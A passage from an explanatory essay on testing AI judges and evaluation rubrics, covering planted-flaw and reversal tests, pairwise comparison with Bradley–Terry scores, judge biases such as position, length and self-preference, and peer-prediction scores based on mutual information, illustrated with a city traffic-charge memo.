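A rubric that rewards only clear writing would score all three as highly as the original. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists similar changes for scientific papers, such as replacing "performs comparably to prior methods" with "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

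### Reversing the conclusion

Another kind of change reverses the conclusion but keeps the reasons. The memo might argue that a charge cut traffic in a similar city, "so a charge will cut traffic here". The tester changes the ending to "so a charge will not cut traffic here". A judge who has followed the reasons should find the second version much weaker.

A memo might contain only S0 and a recommendation: "A charge may affect traffic, so the city should introduce one." If the tester changes the ending to "so the city should not introduce one", the argument is no weaker, because S0 supports neither recommendation. The tester can discover this without knowing whether the charge is a good idea.

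The argument-building tool in *GroundWork* (2026) offers a milder version of the test. In the paper's example, an analyst sets aside the evidence on injuries to see whether the case for citywide bike lanes still holds.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) asked models which of two unstated premises links a reason to a claim. The other premise would link the same reason to the opposite claim. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) negated the claims, which switched the right answers. The models no longer performed well, because they had been choosing premises by their wording.

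Today's models are far better readers, but fluent reasons can still sway them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models on wrong answers. The models accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the explanation was vacuous. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found a similar effect in people, who rated implausible answers higher when a model had written rationales supporting them. If a judge scores a memo and its reversal equally, the problem may be the judge, so it makes sense to test the judge on a good argument first.

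Unequal scores can also mislead, because the judge may already believe that charges work. Having the judge rate both conclusions without reasons controls for this. If the scores are 0.60 and 0.30 without reasons, and 0.65 and 0.30 with reasons, the memo's reasons have widened the gap by only 0.05.

### Repairing a rubric with planted flaws

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MUBRIC*, use planted flaws to improve rubrics. They started with 1,000 tasks, each with a better and a worse response. A language model listed what was wrong with the worse responses and sorted the defects into 201 operators, which are reusable instructions for planting a type of flaw. One operator, for example, keeps the final answer but makes a step in the reasoning invalid. For a new task, the method, called Mubric, works like this:

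1. One model writes a rubric from the task description, and another writes a reference response.
2. A model picks the operators that fit and applies each one separately to the reference response.
3. A model acting as verifier discards any mutant that lacks the intended flaw or is no worse than the original.
4. The judge scores the reference and the mutants with the rubric. A mutant should lose at least 8 points out of 100 overall, or at least 2 out of 4 on some item.
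5. If it doesn't, even when the judge scores it again, a model revises the rubric. The revision stays only if it penalises the same mutants better.

In one example, a response estimates how many words people speak each day. In the mutant, 130 words a minute for 60 minutes comes to 78,000 words instead of 7,800, but the total is still the original 47 trillion. The rubric required consistent arithmetic, yet the judge gave the mutant 100. The revision told the judge to check intermediate calculations, and the score fell to 82.35. The judge had failed to apply an existing criterion, so a different judge might need a different repair.

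Yang and colleagues then tested the rubrics on 703 other tasks, using two models as judges. A rubric counted as correct if a judge using it gave the better of two responses the higher score. Mubric's rubrics were correct 57.27% of the time, 7.48 percentage points more often than the best rival method's. One of the five datasets, which contains 18% of the tasks, accounted for about 60% of this gain.

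Ties seem to have counted as wrong, so 57% may be better than it looks beside the 50% a coin would get. The paper doesn't explain how it handles ties, but under its rule neither response wins one, and one rival scored only 17% on one dataset. Some of Mubric's advantage may therefore come from having fewer ties. Suppose one method is right on 50% of tasks, wrong on 20% and tied on 30%, and another is right on 57%, wrong on 30% and tied on 13%. The second is 7 points ahead, but if a coin decided the ties, the first would lead by 65% to 63.5%.

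The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, used only the weaker judge, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite:

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial rubric, unrevised | 47.94% |
| Revised once by a model, without mutants | 45.38% |
| Revised with operators invented for each task | 44.24% |
| Revised with the 201 operators | 51.78% |

Mutation with the 201 operators added 3.84 points to the initial rubric, which is a better estimate of its value than 7.48. In the third row, the revised rubrics became worse at telling real responses apart, even though the revisions had presumably passed the same retest and so penalised their planted flaws better.

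A rubric tuned on known operators could also miss other kinds of flaw. Yang and colleagues retest each revision on the mutants that prompted it and don't reserve any operators for testing. Still, the gain of 3.84 points on the 703 pairs is evidence that some of the improvement carries over, because those pairs contain real differences in quality that nobody planted. A more direct test would build the rubric without, say, omission operators and then check whether it penalises omissions. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives reason to doubt that it would. It trained models on planted arithmetic errors that closely matched their own, and they still didn't learn to correct themselves.

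### Defects planted in a design

A class diagram is a design that shows the concepts a piece of software deals with, such as patients and appointments, together with their attributes and relationships. Several different diagrams can fit the same description, so there is no single correct one to compare with. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, made 547 mutants from 50 diagrams with 11 operators. Three models, each with two different prompts, then listed the problems they saw. They found 82.4% of the planted defects overall, but the rate varied by type:

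| Planted defect | Killed |
|---|---|
| Missing attribute | 62.3% |
| Missing class (concept) | 72.6% |
| Missing relationship | 72.8% |
| Relationship in the wrong direction | 76.3% |
| Plausible but unjustified class | 76.5% |
| Class from an unrelated domain | 95.8% |
| Attribute from an unrelated domain | 97.8% |

The average therefore depends on the mix, and a tester could raise it by planting more absurdities.

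Human annotators also checked the problems that the judges reported in ten unaltered diagrams. Ranking the six combinations of model and prompt by the planted defects they found gave the same order as the annotators' checks for 11 of the 15 pairs. The two rankings disagreed mainly about judges that report many problems, because a judge that lists everything that might be wrong will often hit the planted defect. GPT-5-mini found almost as many planted defects as GPT-5.3-Codex (86.6% against 87.1%), but only 35.5% of the problems it reported in the unaltered diagrams were valid, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

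The human labels used as the standard were not fully reliable either. Pairs of annotators initially agreed on the label for only 65% of the reported problems, and another annotator settled the rest.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Scientific papers are closer to the council's memo, since they combine evidence, reasoning and conclusions in prose. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught these shares:

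| Planted error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citation | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| General, such as a contradiction | 72.7% | 84.4% |
| Mathematical | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| Numerical | 79.5% | 91.1% |

Citation errors are hard to catch because the reviewer has to know or read the cited paper. The researchers' own system, which always opens the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. The coding agent Claude Code, which could have opened the papers but never did, caught 26.7%. Similarly, a critic who could look up the neighbouring city's metro line may not do so unless the council requires it.

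*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Its best system, also built on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the planted errors. It caught 85.2% of flaws in experiments or analysis, 83.3% of false claims and 70.0% of reasoning errors, but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics. In psychology, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors, and the best of 11 systems caught 71. Together the systems caught 93, so a council could catch many more errors by using several systems.

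Older results were much worse. On *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that undermine a paper's main claims, GPT-5 identified 39.1% of the errors even with ten guesses per paper. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) planted faulty logic in 133 papers, for example by overstating what the results showed. It also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling. For every system tested, the faulty logic changed the reviews' scores, tone and attention to soundness no more than the harmless edits did. A review can mention a flaw without changing much overall, but when *ProReviewer* (2026) checked whether reviews of 115 of these altered papers mentioned the flaws, its best system still found only 27%. That system ran on a small model, so the strongest current models probably do better.

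### Someone has to decide that the change is a flaw

Equivalent mutants, changes that introduce no real error, are a problem here too, and no program can be run to expose them. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of their planted errors by hand and found 33 valid, two that weren't errors and five ambiguous. If the whole set is similar, a perfect reviewer who flagged only the valid errors would score about 83%, so the best system's 71.6% is better than it looks. Annotators for Dycke and Gurevych judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement on this, corrected for chance, was only 0.20. Mubric has a language model decide whether a change introduces a real error, and its developers report no error rate for those decisions.

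Testers can avoid most of this by planting only flaws that the text itself exposes. If the memo's table lists four cities where traffic fell, any reader can see that "all six cities" is wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues restrict themselves to objective errors at a specific place in the text, and accept that this leaves out missing controls and questions of interpretation. The same restriction would leave out the memo's most important inference, that drivers here will react as drivers did elsewhere, because it is a question of interpretation.

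The test also needs sound texts, since a judge who objects to everything catches every planted flaw. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models code describing computer hardware and used simulation to confirm which code was correct. The models rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs only 59 times. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections to clean papers were clearly false. Among mathematical objections, however, 30% were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

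### Real flaws are mostly harder to catch

Mahmud also made the cleanest comparison of real and planted flaws. For each of 42 hardware designs, he had a correct version, one with a bug that a language model had made while writing the code, and one with a planted bug. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). He suggests that planted bugs are easier to catch because each changes one visible symbol, while a real bug is part of model-written code that looks right.

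Evidence from prose also suggests that planted flaws are easier to catch than real ones, but the comparisons are messier. The review system in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) caught over 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. In papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it caught between 16% and 26% of the errors, depending on how closely the review had to match the authors' explanation. However, those explanations were often vague, and the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. Some of the planted contradictions may also have been easy to spot, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit the neighbouring sentences.

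Two narrower tasks show similar gaps between planted and real errors. In *HALLMARK* (2026), GPT-5.1 detected 85% of references the testers had altered but 66% of those a language model had made up. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested checks on answers drawn from a database. Checks that relied on an LLM judge held back 70–90% of planted errors, but the full system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers a model had produced.

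Asking people whether planted flaws look realistic may not help. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators rated models' imitations of students' mistakes as more plausible than the students' real errors (4.27 versus 3.78 on average), because each imitation tended to contain one clean, recognisable mistake. Nguyen and colleagues worry that models may also notice errors written by models most easily.

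Some real errors are easy to catch, though. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) examined 26 mathematics and computer science papers with known errors in equations or proofs, and a single call to a language model would have caught more than half of the errors. Planted flaws can also be hard to catch. Litvak made subtler errors after the systems caught almost all of his first, cruder ones.

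Dycke and Gurevych argue that a system that ignores planted flaws will also fail on real papers, but that success on planted flaws doesn't guarantee success on real ones. The first claim depends on planted flaws being at least as easy to spot as real flaws, which these comparisons mostly found. A council can therefore use planted flaws to reject a bad judge, but it should be slower to trust a judge that passes.

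### Omissions and bad framing

Seven of the 100 errors that Litvak planted were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper he removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system noted that some might be unreported, though a careful reviewer would have. The class-diagram judges also did worst on missing attributes.

Testers can plant an omission by deleting something the original writer included, as 34 of Mubric's operators do. For example, they can delete the sentence about the metro line from a memo, but only if the analyst who wrote the memo thought to mention the line.

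Bad framing is harder still to plant. Suppose the memo compares the charge with doing nothing, although the council's real alternative is to build bus lanes. Every sentence could be true, and the tester would have to rewrite most of a sound memo to plant this flaw. Even Dycke and Gurevych, who carry each planted flaw through the whole paper, needed fewer than three edits per paper on average.

Human reviewers seem to concentrate on problems with a paper as a whole. When Nguyen and colleagues compared comments by people and by AI systems on the same papers, people had written 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the whole paper, such as its novelty. Researchers usually plant errors that test more local criticism, which AI systems already produce in large quantities.

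## Do comparisons of rival answers reward content or presentation?

A judge who can't say how good a memo is may still know which of two memos is better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* by having Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. 51 practising lawyers either scored the answers with an expert rubric or compared them in pairs. The comparisons favoured the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while the rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. A comparison also took less than half as long as scoring with the rubric.

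Someone with a full specification can check which of two programs is right, but if one memo recommends the charge and the other recommends bus lanes, somebody still has to judge which recommendation is better.

People can agree on how two answers differ and still disagree about which is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), two people answer a request for academics' life lessons. One writes, "Don't work harder than the student for their success," and the other writes several sentences about learning from hardship. All seven human judges found the first answer more concise and the second warmer and better justified. Five preferred the second overall, one preferred the first, and one had no preference.

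### From verdicts to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model turns many such verdicts into a ranking. It gives each answer i a score θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

The odds that i beats j are therefore exp(θᵢ − θⱼ). Suppose memo A beats memo B in 75% of comparisons (odds of 3), and B beats C in 60% (odds of 1.5). Then θ_A − θ_B = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and θ_B − θ_C = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If we set C's score to 0, B gets 0.41 and A gets 1.50. Under the model, A would beat C with odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, or 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. With more memos, a program looks for the scores that best fit all the verdicts.

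Adding 10 to every score changes none of these predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. So the scores can't show whether any of the memos is good. Suppose A, B and C all say only S0, that the charge may affect traffic. A says it in two well-formatted pages, B in a paragraph and C in a sentence. If judges reliably like polish, A could still beat B 75% of the time and B could still beat C 60% of the time. The council would get the same ranking every time it repeated the exercise, even though none of the memos is informative.

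Kekatos and colleagues similarly object that a preference between legal answers doesn't provide a grade that still holds when the set of answers changes. The council could add a deliberately empty memo to every set and measure how far above it the judges place the other answers. But this works only if the judges recognise that the memo is empty.

### Position, length and self-preference

Language models now make many of these comparisons, and three of their biases have names:

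- **Position bias** is favouring an answer because of where it appears, for example first.
- **Length bias** is favouring a longer answer by more than its content deserves.
- **Self-preference** is a model's tendency to favour its own answers by more than their quality deserves.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers reported all three in 2023, along with high agreement between models and people.

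Recent measurements of position bias vary widely. Awuni and colleagues tested judges from four older families of open-weight models and found that swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict in 50%, so these judges were partly following the order. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five mostly stronger models, but measured it with pairs of identical answers, which are easy to recognise as a tie. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which include GPT-4o-mini and other older models, favoured the first answer on every criterion. On overall quality, they gave the same verdict in both orders 70.3% of the time.

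The best evidence on current models comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. Some of the longer answers may have been better, and doctors are still checking the rankings.

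Length seems to matter less when one answer is clearly better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 judged pairs with a known better answer. On one benchmark, when the two answers differed in length, it picked the longer one 49.4% of the time, and the longer one was better 49.9% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a pair a tie but the judges didn't, the judges picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. But if judges rely on length when they see little other difference between answers, length bias will be worst for memos that are hard to tell apart.

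Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five models strongly preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Citations can also serve as presentation. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), judges favoured research answers with more diverse citations, although they could not open the cited works.

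Self-preference is harder to measure because a model may rank its own answer first when that answer really is the best. Ansari and colleagues therefore compare each model's ranking of its own answer with the other seven models' rankings of the same answer. If the others put it in fifth place on average and the model that wrote it puts it in third, the bias is two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

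Counting how often each judge preferred its own answers would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals, but the other judges also ranked them highly, and its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above 18.8% of their rivals, yet placed them higher than the other judges did.

The bias was slightly stronger with the authors' names hidden than with them shown, so hiding names isn't a solution. Judges may favour text that resembles their own. Awuni and colleagues found that answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. Adjusting for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced this effect by 61%. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges slightly favoured their own families and a third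 was slightly harder on its own.

### What the corrections are worth

The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and to count a tie if the verdicts conflict. This stops a judge that always picks the first answer from affecting the result. But it also discards any information the judge's verdicts held about the pairs with conflicting verdicts, which were more than half of all pairs in the test by Awuni and colleagues.

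Soumik combined swapping with a rubric and written reasoning. On 400 comparisons, this raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller gains for the other three models. The best combination agreed with people only 71.0% of the time.

To control for length, Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-quality legal answers so that the longer answer in each pair became the shorter one, then had lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. They assumed that being longer helps a better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, length accounts for about 66% of the margin above chance by which lawyers preferred the better answers. If the same share applies to all the comparisons, the 66.9% in the main result would fall to about 56% for answers of equal length, hardly more than the 54.2% for rubrics. But better legal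 answers may be longer because they cover more, so removing the effect of length may also remove some of the effect of quality.

Using judges from several families dilutes self-preference, because most of the judges then come from a different family than the model that wrote the answer. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families changed 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. But a balanced panel can't cancel a preference that every family shares, such as one for long answers.

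Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of such panels overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula then gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

On a set of pairwise comparisons, the result was 2.0, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which is about labelling products, a panel of 21 judges was worth about 2.6 votes but beat every individual judge. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so the council should add a judge from a new family before adding one from a family it already has.

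### Would a judge prefer S2 to S0?

If each memo were a single sentence, a judge would probably prefer S2, the forecast of a 15% cut, to S0. The three levels of legal work differed in precision and in willingness to take a position, and both lawyers and models tended to prefer the higher levels. But the levels also differed in length and in four other qualities, such as completeness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that judges preferred neutral wording to hedged wording, so the "may" in S0 should count against it. The same preference would penalise an analyst who hedges because they are unsure.

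However, answers that take a position without giving reasons score poorly. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), GPT-4o gave very low scores to one-word answers such as "Yes" or "Agree", although these take a clear position. A one-sentence S2 might do badly against two pages of S0 for the same reason.

Changing an answer's style can also reverse a verdict. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the losing answer from each pair and had a model make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. This flipped about 35% of verdicts when judges compared the two answers, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately. On another set, where both answers followed their instructions equally well, judges declared a tie in at most 7.3% of comparisons, but gave both answers the same score at least 84.6% of the time when scoring them separately.

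Judges that scored answers separately still detected those that broke the instructions after the answers were made more assertive, while judges that compared answers often did not. This suggests that separate scores are not stable only because the scale is coarse. The judges were open-weight models that are now old, and presentation may affect newer ones less.

Judges can also give too much credit for detail. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes an "informativeness bias" in judges of answers about images. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When it was wrong in half of the pairs, they did only slightly better than guessing. Such a judge would prefer S2 to S0, but it might also prefer a memo with invented figures to an accurate memo with fewer figures.

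The council could separate content from presentation by having someone write both claims in both styles. Suppose that, in a judge's Bradley–Terry scores, the content of S2 is worth 1.0 more than that of S0, and a long, confident style is worth 1.5 more than a short, plain one:

| First memo | Second memo | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| S2, short | S0, short | 73% |
| S2, long | S0, long | 73% |
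| S2, long | S0, short | 92% |
| S2, short | S0, long | 38% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the styles have to match. This judge rewards content, but the empty memo still usually wins in the last row.

### Ranking answers by whether they survive criticism

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, don't ask judges which answer is better. They ask whether anybody can point to a specific fault in an answer. In their method, critique-resilient benchmarking, models set questions for each other:

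1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The question is kept only if that answer survives criticism from every other model and nobody shows that the question is ill-posed.
2. A second model answers the question. If it gives up, it loses.
3. The first model either accepts the answer or identifies an error, or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
4. The two models can debate the objection. The remaining models then vote on it, and people decide if the vote isn't unanimous.

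The second model wins if its answer survives. A version of the Bradley–Terry model then treats each attempt as a contest between a model and a question:

P(the answer survives) = 1/(1 + exp(α + δ − β)).

Here β is the strength of the model that answers, α is the strength of the model that set the question, and δ is how much harder the question is than the other questions that model set.

Marro and colleagues tested this only on mathematics. Eight models wrote 352 questions across 44 of its branches, which produced 2,464 answers. Scores from some of the questions correctly predicted 92.2% of outcomes on the rest, compared with 64.6% for a base-rate prediction. The ranking also correlated with results on three sets of competition problems (0.82 to 0.85). It hardly changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators, so deciding whether an objection holds seems much easier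 than answering the question.

This should reduce the influence of style, since adjudicators rule on one objection instead of a whole answer. But the method requires that errors have local evidence, such as a counterexample or a faulty step, and Marro and colleagues leave open whether it would work for policy analysis. Critics could dispute the memo's comparison with a neighbouring city at length without finding such evidence.

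S0 would survive here, as it does when people grade critiques, unless the question rules it out. In mathematics, "the answer may vary" doesn't answer a question that asks for a number. The council could likewise ask, "By what percentage will the charge cut traffic within a year?" If it asked a looser question and every memo survived by saying nothing, the scores wouldn't show it, because Marro and colleagues set the average β to zero however good the answers are.

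### Pairwise rewards with changing criteria

Comparisons can also serve as a reward in training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write short fiction. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, such as plot. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.

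Every 100 training steps, the method adds a criterion. The newest one gets half of the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. Suppose there are three criteria, and a story beats six of the others on the newest and three and four of them on the older two. Its reward is

½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 4/7 ≈ 0.68.

The criteria change because a fixed target eventually stops helping. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on it, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. They also applied the method to answers to health questions, adding a criterion every 50 steps. The table compares it with versions that lack one or both of its parts:

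| Training method | Fiction: wins against the original model | Health: improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Changing criteria, separate scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Changing criteria, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

GPT-5.2 judged the fiction in this table. Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On another fiction benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original model's (40.0 against 40.8 out of 100).

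The eight stories share 28 wins, so their average reward on any criterion is 0.5, whether they are all excellent or all empty. Motwani and colleagues see this as an advantage, because comparisons can still rank stories that would all score highly if judged separately. But if the model wrote eight versions of S0, the judge's favorite could still earn a reward close to 1, even though all eight would score zero if judged separately on "gives a figure and a date".

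Switching from separate scores to comparisons added 18.2 percentage points in fiction but only 1.2 in health. Motwani and colleagues think the gain was smaller in health because the criteria there are easier to verify, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment. The council could just as easily verify whether a memo gives a figure, a date and a probability, so it could score each memo on that separately and compare only the memos that pass.

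## Can overlap between independent answers measure information?

Peer prediction doesn't require anyone to judge which of two memos is better. Suppose two analysts write memos about the same city without talking to each other. If reading one memo helps predict what the other contains, both probably carry information about the city, because the city is what connects them. If both analysts would write S0, "the charge may affect traffic", about any city, neither memo helps predict the other.

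### From agreement to mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one report reveals about another. One version of it, based on total variation, is

½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|.

P(x, y) is how often the first analyst reports x and the second reports y about the same city. P(x)P(y) is how often that pair would occur if the reports were unrelated. The sum covers every possible pair.

Suppose the analysts consider many cities and answer yes or no to "Will a charge cut traffic by 15%?" Each says yes half the time. For the same city, both say yes in 40% of cases, both say no in 40%, and each of the two possible disagreements occurs in 10%. If their answers were unrelated, each of the four combinations would occur in 25% of cases. Each actual frequency differs from 25% by 15 percentage points, or 0.15, so the mutual information is ½ × 4 × 0.15 = 0.30. If both analysts always answer "it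 may", P(x, y) and P(x)P(y) are both 1, so the mutual information is 0 even though they always agree.

Nobody can list every possible memo, so *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) estimates the total with a critic, a language model that sees two reports and decides whether they have the same source. Some pairs do, and the others are shuffled. Suppose the critic answers "same source" for 80% of the real pairs and 30% of the shuffled ones. The difference, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, is a lower bound on the mutual information, which equals the largest difference any critic could achieve. A critic that always answers "same source" gets 1 − 1 = 0.

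### Why padding shouldn't help

By the data-processing inequality, if an analyst alters a memo without looking at the city or the other memo again, the mutual information between the two memos can't rise. If one of the analysts above replaced half of her answers with coin tosses, agreement would fall from 80% to 65% and the mutual information from 0.30 to 0.15. Adding the same filler to every memo, or rewriting them all in a grander style, would at best leave the mutual information unchanged.

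The guarantee holds only if the two reports are independent apart from their common source, so the analysts can't copy from each other or agree on what to write. The alteration also can't add anything new from the source. For example, if an analyst goes back to the city for the number of tiles on the town hall roof and adds it to the report, the overlap may grow if the other report also gives that number.

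The inequality also applies to the true mutual information, not to a language model's estimate of it. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an altered text is certain to score lower on average only if the alteration reduces the true value by more than twice the maximum error in the average estimate. If that error can be up to 0.08 in either direction, the reduction must exceed 0.16. An alteration that lowers the true value from 0.50 to 0.40 could therefore raise the average score from 0.42 to 0.48. The maximum error also has to hold for the altered texts, which may be unlike anything the critic handles well.

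Such errors occurred in one of Robertson and Koyejo's tests, where switching the case of letters at regular intervals raised the average score by 0.07 without giving the critic any new information about the source.

### Tests against ordinary judges

Robertson and Koyejo used ten datasets of translations, summaries and reviews of research papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote each text under about 30 instructions. Some instructions were to write a faithful text or change the style, and others were to distort the content or make minimal effort. The same model served as the critic and as an ordinary judge of quality. The critic's scores separated the good-faith texts from the rest by more than half a standard deviation on all ten datasets. The judge's scores did so on nine datasets when it was given the source and on four when it wasn't.

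The overlap scores were least useful for the reviews, which are the closest of these texts to a policy memo:

| Review | Overlap score | Judge with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, by the model | 0.901 | 0.698 |
| Low effort, by the model | 0.894 | 0.539 |
| With altered results, by the model | 0.893 | 0.565 |
| With a misdescribed method, by the model | 0.758 | 0.615 |
| By the actual human reviewers | 0.818 | 0.436 |

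A low-effort review lost almost no score, probably because a few specific details are enough to identify the paper. Memos have the same problem. If two memos both say that a charge in Leeds may affect traffic in Leeds, a critic can match them by the name of the city. The memos share information, but the council already had it. The human reviews scored below both the low-effort reviews and those with altered results, perhaps because one model wrote all the non-human reviews and tended to notice the same things each time.

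Xu and colleagues tested a finer version that splits the reference report into separate statements and uses a model to judge whether the candidate report supports each one. It then subtracts the share of statements the candidate supports in reports on unrelated tasks. If a memo supports 80% of the statements in the other analyst's memo and 20% of those in memos about other cities, it scores 0.6. A platitude adds little to the score because it supports both kinds of statement.

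They ran 37 tests in which they damaged a text, for example by deleting every other sentence, and 30 in which they tried to inflate its score without adding content. They also included an older measure from *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), which calculates how much more probability a language model assigns to the reference when given the candidate.

| Score | Damage not penalised (of 37) | Manipulation rewarded (of 30) |
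|---|---|---|
| Overlap of whole reports | 15 | 0 |
| Overlap by statement | 3 | 0 |
| Change in the reference's probability | 5 | 7 |
| Four LLM judges | 4–10 | 18–26 |

The zero for statements is impressive because that version also detected nearly all the damage. The zero for whole reports isn't impressive by itself, since a score that didn't depend on the text would also reward none of the manipulations.

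One manipulation made firm claims noncommittal, changing "the method is effective" to "the method may have some merit", which is the step from S1 towards S0. All four judges gave the hedged versions significantly higher scores on all five datasets where Xu and colleagues tried it. Some of the increase probably came from the polish that any rewrite by a model adds, since simple rephrasing also raised most of the judges' scores. The statement scores didn't rise, but they fell by at most 0.19 standard deviations, so even statement scoring hardly penalises an analyst for hedging a claim.

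Only two of the seven datasets, reviews for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 and peer-grading reports, use another person's report as the reference. The other five compare each text with a reference that the researchers treat as correct, and the council has no such reference. On the two peer datasets, the statement version passed all 24 tests, while the judges rewarded 7 to 12 of the 12 manipulations. But the judges agreed better with human ratings. On the peer-grading reports, their correlation with those ratings was 0.53 to 0.63, compared with 0.47 for statements and 0.04 for whole reports.

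### A shared mistake scores better than an original insight

A reviewer can read the whole paper under review, but nobody can read a city in that way. Analysts fill the gaps with theories and models, which they often share. Let half of the cities really see a 15% cut, and let each analyst's mistakes be equally common in both directions. The mutual information is then the agreement rate minus 0.5:

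| Pair of analysts | Agreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both use one faulty traffic model and are wrong about the same 20% of cities | 100% | 0.50 |
| One uses that model, the other is always right | 80% | 0.30 |
| Each is wrong about 20% of cities, independently | 68% | 0.18 |

Suppose the council hires two analysts who use the faulty model and a third who has found its flaw and is always right. The first two each average 0.40 against the others and the third averages 0.30, so the council would rank the best analyst last. Robertson and Koyejo accept that their score measures "information shared with peers, not correctness".

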